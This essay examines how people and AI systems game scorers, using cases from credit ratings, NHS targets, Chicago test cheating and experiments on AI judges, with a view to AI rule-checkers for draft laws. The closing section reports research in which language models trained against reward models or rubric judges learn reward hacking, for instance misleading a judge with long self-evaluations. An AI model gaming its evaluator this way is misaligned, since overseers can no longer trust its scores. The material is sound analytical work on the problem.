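These changes required no new text from any government. They were possible because the scoring involved judgement and the people doing it had a stake in the results. An LLM that rates whether a rule is "proportionate" leaves much more room for dispute than a checker that only looks for dead cross-references, and a manager who dislikes the rating can change the prompt without involving anyone else. The Bank's staff at least knew they were changing the data, and some eventually reported it.

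Scoring methods are sometimes changed for legitimate reasons. The Bank removed the index's labour components after unions and the International Labour Organization objected that the index did not account for deregulation's effects on workers. But changes also make scores hard to compare over time. India's rise from 130th to 100th in 2017 was much celebrated, but Kar and colleagues cite a recalculation with one consistent method, in which the rise is much smaller.

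### Avoiding White House review

Proposers can also avoid having a text scored. In the United States, most federal agencies must send their important regulations to a White House office before publishing them. If a rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency must include a full analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. The office can ask for changes or send the rule back.

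Nou (2013), in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review*, argues that agencies whose aims differ from the president's can protect their decisions by making them harder to review. The White House staff is too small to examine everything closely. An agency might put a policy into guidance, a document that explains how it reads the law, instead of a regulation. It might write a cost-benefit analysis that takes weeks to check, submit the rule when reviewers are short of time, or win support from other agencies so that rejecting the rule would cause a wider conflict.

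Only some of these choices change the rule itself. Those that do can cause harm even if the policy is sound. A business may find it harder to challenge guidance than a regulation, and the public can't easily use an analysis that an agency has made hard to follow. But an agency may have honest reasons for each choice, since guidance is quicker and some rules are complicated.

Nou presents her argument as a theory to be tested, and the evidence partly supports it. The political scientist Rachel Potter found in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) that agencies speed rules up when the political climate suits them and slow them down when it doesn't. That fits Nou's prediction about timing, though it concerns when agencies finish a rule, not what they write in it. Connor Raso's earlier *Strategic or Sincere?* (2010) found evidence against the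 prediction about guidance. Agencies issued few significant guidance documents compared with the number of rules, and one would expect more if they often used guidance to escape the rulemaking process. But his figures depended partly on which documents agencies listed as significant, so they could leave out the guidance that avoided the process most successfully.

The $100 million threshold would allow a sharper test. An agency with a rule worth $150 million a year could split it into two worth $75 million each, or choose assumptions that bring the estimate down to $95 million. If many agencies did so, an unusually large number of rules would fall just below the threshold. Someone would still have to read the rules to see whether an agency had split one policy or written two separate ones.

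AI checkers would change which of these tactics work. Software can process a 600-page analysis in minutes, so length would offer less protection than it does against a small staff. The software might even expose agencies that pad their analyses. Moving a policy into a document that the checker never receives would work just as well as it did for the complicated parts of the Danish pension.

### Executive pay and proxy advisers

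Executive pay is the only case here where researchers have tried to measure whether writing for the scorer made the text worse. Since 2011, most large US companies have had to hold regular shareholder votes on executive pay. The votes don't bind the company, but losing one is embarrassing. Big investment funds own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every pay plan, so many buy recommendations from proxy advisers, mainly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Both publish guidelines on what they favour and oppose.

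A company can learn before a shareholder vote what will count against it. In 2011 the proxy adviser ISS recommended voting against the pay of General Electric's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, because of a stock option grant. General Electric attached performance conditions to the options, and ISS changed its recommendation.

Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal studied the first year of compulsory shareholder votes on pay in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (2015). They found that the advisers' recommendations had a substantial effect on the results, and that a significant number of companies had changed their pay plans before the vote in ways that matched the advisers' known preferences. When companies announced these changes, their share prices fell on average, relative to the market. Prices should have risen a little if the new plans were better for shareholders.

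According to the paper, the advisers led boards to make choices that reduced the value of their companies. This required no deception, because a company that adds a performance condition has really added it. The likely problem is that a standard condition suits some companies badly. For example, a drug company with one product in trials may need to keep its chief scientist through several years of losses, and a plan tied to annual share returns would encourage the scientist to leave.

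Still, a fall in the share price is weaker evidence of a worse pay plan than it seems. It reflects what investors thought that day, and they can be wrong. Investors may also learn something else from a rushed change to the plan, for instance that the board expects to lose the vote or has fallen out with its largest shareholders, so the price could fall even if the new plan is an improvement. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal show fairly convincingly that companies changed their plans to suit the scorer. Their evidence that the plans got worse is good, but it depends on how one interprets the share price reaction.

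In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset-management business would stop using outside proxy advisers for its US votes and rely instead on an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ. The system analyses data from company meetings and makes recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers. They can presumably disagree with it, so its role is advisory, at least formally.

If other large investors follow, companies would face several private systems instead of two advisers with published guidelines. A pay consultant could no longer look up what to write, but could run draft plans through a commercial LLM and see which features it criticises. It is unclear whether boards would then write better plans or only plans that score better, and a study like the one from 2015 would need data from several seasons of votes to answer that.

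## Does a measure keep its meaning once it decides outcomes?

Once people write for a score, a good score may stop being evidence of a good text. Measuring how much of its value as evidence the score loses, and how quickly, requires comparing it with a second measure of quality, ideally both before and after the score began to count. Nobody has done that for an AI rule-checker. Researchers have come close in finance, hospitals and schools, where numbers helped decide which securities investors could buy, which managers kept their jobs and which students moved up a grade. Credit ratings are the closest parallel, because bankers put together a proposal and ran it through the rating agency's own software. The evidence from hospitals and schools mostly shows what happens when people supply the data on their own work.

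### Credit ratings built to a formula

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a fund that buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for them by selling its own securities in layers, called tranches. When borrowers in the pool default, the bottom tranche takes the losses first, and the top tranche loses money only after the layers beneath it are gone.

In *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) studied 531 CDOs backed by company loans, issued between 2000 and the autumn of 2007 and rated by Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the main credit-rating agencies. The loans were typically rated B+, well within the "junk" range. Yet 70.7% of the value of the securities that bankers built from them was rated AAA, the top rating.

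A AAA rating can be reasonable even when some of the underlying loans default, because the layers beneath the AAA tranche absorb losses first. In one $300 million deal from 2003, the AAA tranche made up 79% of the deal, and the layers beneath it could absorb almost $64 million of losses. If investors recovered half the money on each defaulted loan, about 42% of the pool would have to default before the AAA holders lost anything. Whether AAA was the right rating depended on how likely that was, which S&P worked out in five steps.

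1. It estimated each loan's chance of default from the loan's rating, type and maturity.
2. It simulated how many loans would default together, using assumed correlations between companies.
3. It looked up how often AAA company bonds default. Over seven years, the figure was 0.14%.
4. It found the level of defaults that the simulated pool had no more than a 0.14% chance of exceeding. In a typical deal, this was about 41%.
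5. The bank arranging the deal then had to show that the tranche would still pay in full at that level.

The 41% depends heavily on the assumed correlations. In a pool of 100 loans, each with a 20% chance of default, the chance of more than 41 defaults is less than one in 100,000 if the loans default independently. If they all default in a recession and none default otherwise, the chance is 20%. Nobody can observe the true correlation directly, and S&P changed its assumptions in December 2005.

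S&P gave arrangers its rating software for free, so they could test a deal before the rating committee saw it. One output showed what percentage of the assets they could remove, or had to add, for the deal to provide "just enough" support for a given rating. If the model underestimated the risk of some kind of loan, using those loans would be a cheap way to reach the rating. An arranger looking for the cheapest deal that passed would tend to choose them, even without knowing why they were cheap.

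Benmelech and Dlugosz think the software made this kind of targeting easy, but part of their evidence about how arrangers used it is anecdotal, and one of their own tables shows that arrangers usually gave AAA tranches more protection than the software required. According to the arrangers' simulations, a typical AAA tranche needed to withstand defaults of 41% and could withstand 48.5%. The margin was smaller for BBB tranches, several levels down, which typically needed to withstand 26% and could withstand 28%.

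The deals did become very uniform, with four combinations of tranches accounting for 63% of them. The pools also got riskier. Deals backed by BB loans, one grade better than B, had almost disappeared by 2006. But the AAA share of new deals fell only a little, from 75% in 2001 to 69% in 2007.

Ratings collapsed most severely for CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debts. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007. In 500 of these, the rating fell by more than ten notches, which is enough to take a AAA security to junk. More than 11,000 of the downgrades during the crisis affected securities that had been AAA. Ratings of CDOs backed by company loans had not collapsed on a comparable scale by early 2009, and most of their downgrades were in the middle tranches.

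Since arrangers of company-loan deals had the software too, access to it can't explain the collapse by itself. Issuers could also choose who rated them. Tranches rated by only one agency, S&P in particular, were more likely to be downgraded. According to NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis*, a summary of this research, S&P put 35 tranches from 18 deals on watch for a possible downgrade when it updated its criteria in December 2005, and 14 of those deals had ratings from S&P alone. Their issuers may have gone to the most lenient agency. But most tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping around probably explains only part of the failure.

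### What lenders stopped finding out

A lender who talks to a borrower can learn things that no form records. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives two examples, how secure the borrower's job is and whether a large expense is coming up. Economists call this soft information. A credit score is hard information, because a stranger can verify it.

From about 2000, American lenders sold more and more of their subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) to investors who saw only hard information. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) found that lenders came to base interest rates only on what they reported to investors, ignoring other facts relevant to whether a borrower would repay.

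A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same loan. Ten of them would default, at a cost of $40,000 each. Interviewing everyone costs $100,000 and lets the lender spot eight of the ten. A lender that keeps all its loans saves $320,000 by turning those eight away, which is $220,000 more than the interviews cost. If it sells some loans, at a price that just covers what it lent, it saves money only on the loans it keeps. Once it sells more than about 69% of them, the interviews cost more than they save.

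With interviews, the lender makes 92 loans and two default, a rate of about 2%. Without them, it makes 100 loans and ten default. A statistical model fitted to the older loans would predict a default rate of about 2% for people with this credit score, but the true rate would now be almost five times as high. Nobody has faked a credit score, and every score describes the applicant as accurately as before. The scores predicted defaults well in the old data partly because the lender was also interviewing applicants.

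Rajan, Seru and Vig's 2009 draft measures this on subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006. A borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The interest rate also became a worse predictor of default as lenders sold more of their loans, according to Seru, Rajan and Vig (2015), a working-paper version of the study.

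The three economists then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold a smaller share of their loans, and used it to predict defaults on loans from 2001 onwards. It predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as lenders sold a larger share. The errors were largest for people with low credit scores, little paperwork or large loans relative to the value of their homes, for whom a lender's own enquiries had been most useful. As a check, they fitted a similar model to part of the early period and used it on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000. Its average error was about zero, so models of this kind did not fail merely because they were a year or two old.

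Falling house prices do not explain all of the model's error, since it also predicted too few defaults for loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising. When Rajan and his co-authors allowed for later changes in house prices and kept refitting the model to more recent loans, about half of the error remained. Lenders' behaviour may explain only part of that half, since other things about the market changed as well. Default models have also failed in an era with hardly any private securitisation, so they can fail for reasons other than lost soft information.

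Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted this neglect, and these results give a rough estimate of its size. It took hold within a few years. The errors appear in loans from 2001, but S&P did not raise its predicted defaults on loans without documentation until November 2007, when it raised them by about 60%.

A rule-checker's scores could become misleading in the same way if officials stopped visiting factories because the checker gave them no credit for it.

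### English hospitals under star ratings

From 2001 to 2005, every trust (a local organisation within England's National Health Service) received an annual rating of zero to three stars (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, but a few key ones, mainly about waiting times, mattered most. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a higher risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

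Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were attending. The National Audit Office found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

Ambulance trusts provide a cleaner comparison because their target stayed the same while the consequences changed. From 1996, they were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40%. The target began to count heavily towards star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported almost 70%.

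Some of that improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, but some trusts' records had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just above it. Trusts also differed on what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%, so they were not measuring the same thing.

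Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. To meet a limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys for a bed, staff put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Other hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations when performance was being measured, which shortened waits only for that period. The worst documented harm occurred at an eye department that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

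Patient surveys give some idea of how far the official figures differed from patients' experience. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of the patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. If patients remembered correctly, the official figures were about 20 points too high both times. But the survey figure also rose by eight points, which supports the official evidence that waits were getting shorter. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, or count from a different moment than the hospital does.

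Bevan and Hood can't say how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Those studies began with particular inquiries and spot checks, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The best evidence of real improvement is the comparison with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had similar health services but no star ratings. In March 2003, 10% of patients on waiting lists for planned hospital admission in Scotland had waited more than a year, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. England reported virtually none. Auditors who visited 41 English trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in 19 and deliberate misreporting in three, but cheating on that scale could hardly explain the whole gap. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in the LSE's account of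 Bevan's research, concluded that there was "no doubt" the approach had worked, because it made managers concentrate on waiting times.

Shorter waits don't necessarily mean better care, though. One study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. This doesn't show that the targets weakened the link, because nobody had measured it before the targets were introduced. But the ratings would not have helped an adult choose a hospital for intensive care.

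### Teacher cheating in Chicago

Until 1996, Chicago's teachers and parents mainly used scores on the annual reading and mathematics tests to track children's progress. Then the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached the national norm in reading. A school that stayed on probation without improving could have its staff dismissed or moved. From 1997, students in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade.

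In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had altered answer sheets or otherwise supplied answers. They had every student's answer to every question in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000, and they looked for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and then stalled or fell the next, as expected if the students had not learned the material. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as a block of identical ones in the middle of the test. These signs are only weakly related in ordinary classes, but jumps in scores were far more common than expected among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating.

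They estimate that it occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year. The method misses many cases. When they tested it by correcting six answers for half the students in a class, it detected the changes less than 60% of the time.

Cheating increased after the reforms, but only in classes with weak results. In a class whose previous scores were one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, and the end of automatic promotion raised it by about 0.65. These are large increases compared with the average rate of 1.1%. Classes with above-average results, which faced little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. The probation policy had this effect even though the city never carried out its threat to replace the staff of an elementary school on probation during those years.

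In the spring of 2002, Chicago let Jacob and Levitt retest over 100 classes a few weeks after the official exam, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table shows how much scores had risen since the previous spring, as measured by each test.

| Classes | Reading gain, official test | Reading gain, retest | Maths gain, official test | Maths gain, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
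| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In maths, the classes of likely cheats and of apparently excellent teachers had almost the same official gains. Jacob and Levitt had told the two groups apart by their students' answer patterns, and the retest supported the distinction. Scores fell by 10.7 points in the likely cheats' classes but by only 3.3 in the apparently excellent teachers' classes. In reading, the likely cheats' classes lost more than half their gain. The randomly chosen classes kept 84% of theirs, so for most classes the official score still measured roughly what it was supposed to.

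Cheating of this kind therefore has little effect on the average score. Even if 5% of classes had inflated their reading gains by 16 points, the citywide average would have been only 0.8 points too high, compared with a typical gain of 14.3. But if a district gave prizes to the classes with the largest gains, many of the cheating classes would win.

The retest groups were small, with 16 to 39 classes per subject in those chosen by their scores and answers. The retest also used the same kind of exam as the official one, so students who had drilled for it for months would have kept their gains. A different exam with no stakes would test more strictly what they had learned. Jacob and Levitt cite other research in which schools moved time away from untested subjects, which neither exam would reveal.

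### What the cases have in common with an AI checker

The cases differ in how well people knew the scoring method, how sharp the pass mark was, what was at stake, and whether anyone had an independent measure of quality. The last row of the table shows how an AI rule-checker would probably compare.

| Case | Knowledge of the scoring | Pass mark | Stake | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
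| CDO ratings | Arrangers could run the agency's software | Sharp, one for each rating | Which investors could buy, and at what price | Defaults, years later, and sometimes another agency's rating |
| Subprime default models | Lenders knew which facts investors saw | No single one | Sale of the loan | Defaults, within a few years |
| Hospital targets | Published | Sharp, such as four hours or eight minutes | Managers' jobs and reputations | Patient surveys and occasional spot checks |
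| Chicago tests | Test versions came round again every few years | Sharp, for schools and students | Probation, or repeating a grade | The retest of 2002 |
| AI rule-checker | Often good, through the tool itself or a similar model | Sharp if a pass is required | From a comment in the margin to the fate of the rule | Often none for years |

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since the stakes were high in all of them. We can learn more from comparisons within a single case.

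The strongest evidence is about stakes. English ambulance trusts reported much better times once an old target began to affect their ratings, and in Chicago cheating rose mainly in the classes that the new policies threatened. Credit ratings had high stakes partly because regulators and investors used them in their own rules. By 2008, at least 44 of the US securities regulator's rules and forms relied on ratings, and in a survey of 200 pension plan sponsors and investment managers, 75% had a minimum rating for the bonds they would buy. An AI checker's score could become important in the same way without the checker's makers intending it, for instance if a budget office agreed to look only at drafts above a certain score. An agency that starts with an advisory checker should therefore track who else starts using its scores.

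Sharp pass marks seem to determine where the distortion appears. Ambulance times bunched at eight minutes. In an earlier version of their paper, Jacob and Levitt found that teachers cheated most for students in the second-lowest quarter nationally, which makes sense if they were trying to get more students up to the national norm. But the default model lost accuracy even though there was no single pass mark. If an agency replaces pass or fail with a score out of 100, it may get less bunching, but its drafters could still neglect whatever the score leaves out.

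The effect of knowing the scoring method is harder to assess. CDO arrangers knew more about it than anyone else in these cases, but ratings held up much better for company loans than for mortgages. Mortgage lenders needed to know only which facts investors would see. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt found no significant difference in cheating between years with a new version of the test and years with an old one. Drafters who use an AI checker will often be in a similar position to the arrangers, because many can run a draft through the tool or a similar model as often as they like. It is also usually easier for drafters to reword a sentence than it was for arrangers to replace a loan.

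The biggest difference is in the independent measure. A bad mortgage can usually be identified within a few years, when the borrower stops paying. The effects of a bad rule usually take longer to appear, and people may still disagree about whether the rule caused them. Rajan, Seru and Vig could date the failure of their default model because they had a record of each loan's outcome. To do the same for a checker, an agency would have to keep every draft's score and later find out how well each rule had worked.

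## How people and AI systems write for an AI judge

Researchers can quickly test whether an AI judge changes what people write by telling some writers that an AI will assess them and others that a person will, then comparing what each group writes. The writers in these experiments were mostly job applicants and online workers, and the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from company reports. None of these studies involved people drafting rules for an AI checker, so the results apply to drafting only as far as the tasks resemble it.

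### Writing for an imagined judge

People present themselves differently when they hear that an AI will assess them, even if they know nothing about what it rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports this effect in 12 studies with more than 13,000 people. In one, participants imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor described their approach as more analytical than those who expected a person did (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed more strongly that analytical qualities mattered to the assessor.

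Nothing is at stake in an imagined application, so a later study offered 1,789 people a real place in a research pool. They ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. People who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking put the analytical qualities slightly higher than people who expected a human judge. The positions of the four analytical qualities could add up to anything from 10, if all four came first, to 26, if all four came last. The typical total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm and 18 for people who expected a human.

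To check whether the belief about AI caused the change, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, and the effect disappeared. Other participants wrote why an algorithm might be able to consider emotions and intuition, and they ranked the analytical qualities even lower than people who expected a human judge did.

People in the study by Goergen and colleagues were adapting to what they believed about AI assessors. The study didn't test whether an AI assessor would actually reward analytical answers. Similarly, a drafter who thinks software favors numbers might replace "fair" with a percentage, even if the checker would have accepted "fair". Rules could then become narrower even though the tool didn't require it. In the study's exploratory results, people under AI assessment also gave less weight to creativity and to ethical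 and social considerations.

Another of the studies included people who described themselves with no assessor. They rated how analytical their approach was at 5.42, compared with 5.60 under human assessment and 5.85 under AI assessment. This supports the point that people adapt to human reviewers too, but the shift under AI assessment was more than twice as large. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them might have crossed that line anyway, since people's answers vary from one survey to the next.

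The effect was smaller but still present when participants were told that an AI would assess them first and a person would then decide. Their rankings fell between those of the other two groups. Making a checker advisory may therefore do less to stop adaptation than its designers expect.

### Longer captions, and more pasted text

Most of those studies used self-ratings and rankings. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) instead paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures each. They told some workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the others that a graduate student would. Both groups knew that captions would be graded on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a $1 bonus. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption out of 9, whichever judge its writer had expected.

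| | Writers who expected a person | Writers who expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who wrote for ChatGPT wrote more in less time. They also pasted text 93% more often, a sign that they had used an outside tool. It is less clear whether their captions were worse, because ChatGPT rated them lower but the graduate students rated them slightly higher.

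Much of the disagreement comes from caption length. Each extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the students and half a point more from ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer than those written for a person. That difference alone would predict a student score about 0.22 points higher, but the students scored them only 0.10 higher. At equal length, both the students and ChatGPT gave higher scores to the captions written for a person.

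I don't think that settles the matter, because the extra length was a response to the judge, and longer captions often contain more detail. A client who wants detailed captions might prefer the ones written for ChatGPT. Comparing texts at equal length makes more sense for rules. A regulation that is 10% longer takes everyone more time to read, so the extra text has to be worth reading.

Almog and colleagues also suggest that the workers expected human graders to prefer concise captions, but the student graders rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. The workers may also have cared more about impressing a person. Those with a human judge said that a high grade, apart from any money, made them happier than those with an AI judge said it did (4.41 against 4.09 out of 5). A drafter whose colleagues no longer read drafts could lose that motivation without trying to game anything.

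Pasting didn't explain the lower quality, since the pasted captions tended to get better grades. But outside tools could also change the meaning of legal text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), LLMs revised essays that people had written in 2021, before LLMs were in wide use. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the LLMs significantly changed the meaning. That may not matter much in an essay, but a small edit to a benefits rule can change who qualifies.

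AI judges are tempting because they can cost much less than human ones. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT, plus a day of programming, compared with $6,480 with the students.

### Company reports that software reads first

Companies have had more than a decade to learn how investors' software reads their reports, while the caption writers had about an hour to adapt to their judge. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) estimated each company's machine readership from how often computers downloaded its filings and how many of its shares belonged to investors equipped with AI. Companies with higher machine readership wrote filings that were easier for software to process and avoided language that algorithms classify as negative.

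That pattern could have another cause, such as better results at the companies that attract such investors. The researchers therefore looked at what happened after 2011, when the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial writing. General dictionaries had been a poor guide because they treat routine accounting words such as "liability" as negative. Cao, Jiang and colleagues' 2020 draft compares words that algorithms count as negative with words that only dictionaries meant for human readers count as negative. After the list was published, companies with many machine readers cut back on the first kind relative to the second. Better results alone should have made both kinds rarer.

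If the list contains "terminated", a company that has lost its largest customer can write that the contract "came to an end" and lower its negative score without changing the news. A word list can't detect this, but a language model might, because it processes words in context. Cao and colleagues found that measured negativity also fell in response to BERT, a language model that became available in 2018, so companies continued to adapt when the software became more sophisticated. Managers changed how they spoke, too. On recorded calls, voice-analysis software rated managers at companies with many machine readers as more positive and excited.

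Of the studies of writers, this is the closest parallel to rule-drafting. Lawyers review filings carefully, and false statements can lead to lawsuits. The companies also adapted without having to reach a pass mark, since no investor's algorithm can stop a company from filing. The study can't show whether readers ended up worse informed. A filing that software can process easily may help everyone, and a calmer word is sometimes more accurate. In their summary, Cao, Jiang and colleagues allow for both better dissemination of information and manipulation.

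### Whether an AI judge is harder to please than a formula

Defenders of AI judges argue that a language model can assess meaning that a formula misses. A program that counts definitions gives full credit for a circular one, but a language model may detect the circularity. It can also flag a bad definition that nobody thought to write a test for. Filler that passes a fixed formula should therefore fail more often under an AI judge.

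The caption experiment gives this some support. ChatGPT gave less credit for length than the graduate students did, and it preferred the captions by people who had not been writing for it. Studies of search systems provide more support. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* reviews studies in which developers built an LLM judge into a search system to help choose its results, and human assessors confirmed that the results were better. Writing for an AI judge can therefore lead to real improvement.

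But an LLM also has preferences that nobody chose. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested one of them with 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé, had an LLM write a new one from the rest, and kept its length within the normal human range. The LLM then chose the stronger of the two summaries, which described the same person and career.

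Most models strongly preferred their own version. Xu and colleagues measure the preference as

P(chooses its own summary) − P(chooses the other summary)

with the quality of the writing held constant. This gap was between 67 and 82 percentage points for the major models. A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary about 91 times in 100. To separate taste from quality, the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, and for some models they also had people judge which summary was better.

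Part of what is called self-preference here could be a preference for LLM prose in general. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 didn't consistently prefer their own summaries to those of other LLMs, though DeepSeek-V3 did, by 69 points over Llama and 28 over GPT-4o. If the preference is partly general, an applicant would gain from using almost any popular model.

The gap also overstates what an applicant would gain in practice, because it comes from choices between two descriptions of the same person that differ only in their writing. When Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations, candidates who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. Telling the judge to ignore where a text came from, or letting several models vote, cut the preference for LLM text over human text by 17% to 63%. The models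 date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current ones.

Asking an LLM to rewrite a draft could therefore raise its score from a rule-checker even if no one has thought harder about the rule. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, this is a shortcut that takes almost no time. Agencies that draft and check with the same model would gain the most. A trade union or small town that writes its own text could score lower for reasons unrelated to what it proposes.

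On this evidence, an AI judge is harder to satisfy with crude filler than a formula is, but a drafter can probably raise its score with polish, which LLMs now make easy to add. None of these studies scored the same drafts with both a formula and an AI judge, the comparison needed to tell which is easier to game.

### Legal readings that change with irrelevant details

A checker that applies rules to cases has to decide what the words in the rules mean. Supporters of using LLMs for this say the models have learned from a vast record of ordinary language and cost far less than expert evidence. The legal scholars Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reran some of the supporters' experiments in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026).

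One case concerned a couple whose prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage up to the date when either filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Two supporters of the method, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, had put the question to an LLM, and its answer strongly favoured the second. The table shows the results when Grimmelmann and colleagues changed details irrelevant to the answer.

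| Change | Effect on the LLM's answer |
|---|---|
| A later version of the model | From "second", by more than 100 to 1, to "first", by more than 2 to 1 |
| "The date of the … filing" in place of "the … filing" in the answer | From "first", by 2 to 1, to "second", by 5 to 1 |
| Swapping the order of two multiple-choice options | Two models kept choosing option A, whichever date it stood for |
| Swapping the spouses' names | GPT-4 Turbo's chance of immediately answering "second" went from 18% to 49% |

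Another experiment tested whether "flood" in an insurance policy includes man-made floods, using the numbers by which LLMs represent words. The method had two technical settings with two reasonable options each, and each of the four combinations gave a different result.

An unreliable AI judge is mainly a first-order risk if nobody chooses their wording with the judge in mind. It becomes a second-order risk when a proposer can try several wordings. In Le and colleagues' test, paraphrasing alone changed one policy forecast in twelve. If each paraphrase had an independent one-in-twelve chance of changing a verdict, a proposer who tried ten would have a 58% chance of changing it at least once. The real chance would vary a lot between cases, since the verdict may never change in a clear case but may change on the second attempt in a borderline one.

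Most of the models that Grimmelmann and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. The GPT-4 models seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, and newer models may well be more consistent. But the GPT-4 models had their own weakness, a sensitivity to the spouses' names, which a lawyer would be unlikely to think of checking.

### AI systems that learn from an AI judge

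AI developers know this problem well because they train language models on scores from other models. An early kind of AI judge was the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will like. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a second, "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. As they pushed the ordinary reward model's score higher, by selecting answers or by training, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

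Many developers now use an LLM judge with a rubric, a written list of criteria, which is close to how an AI rule-checker works. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

A writer can learn to exploit a judge's biases because, unlike random noise, they are systematic. A judge may favour long answers, flattery, or a writer's assurance that the answer is complete. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored well, including answers that scored well because of these biases. Reward hacking occurs when bias adds more and more to the score while true quality stays level or falls. Developers find this hard to detect because they can't observe true quality directly.

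Giving the judge a rubric doesn't prevent gaming. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models misled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own work. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites research in which models learned to satisfy the letter of a rubric while their answers got worse overall. These results suggest that even if an agency's checker asks for "a reasoned account of costs" instead of counting cost figures, a drafter with enough attempts can find text that looks like a reasoned account to the judge.

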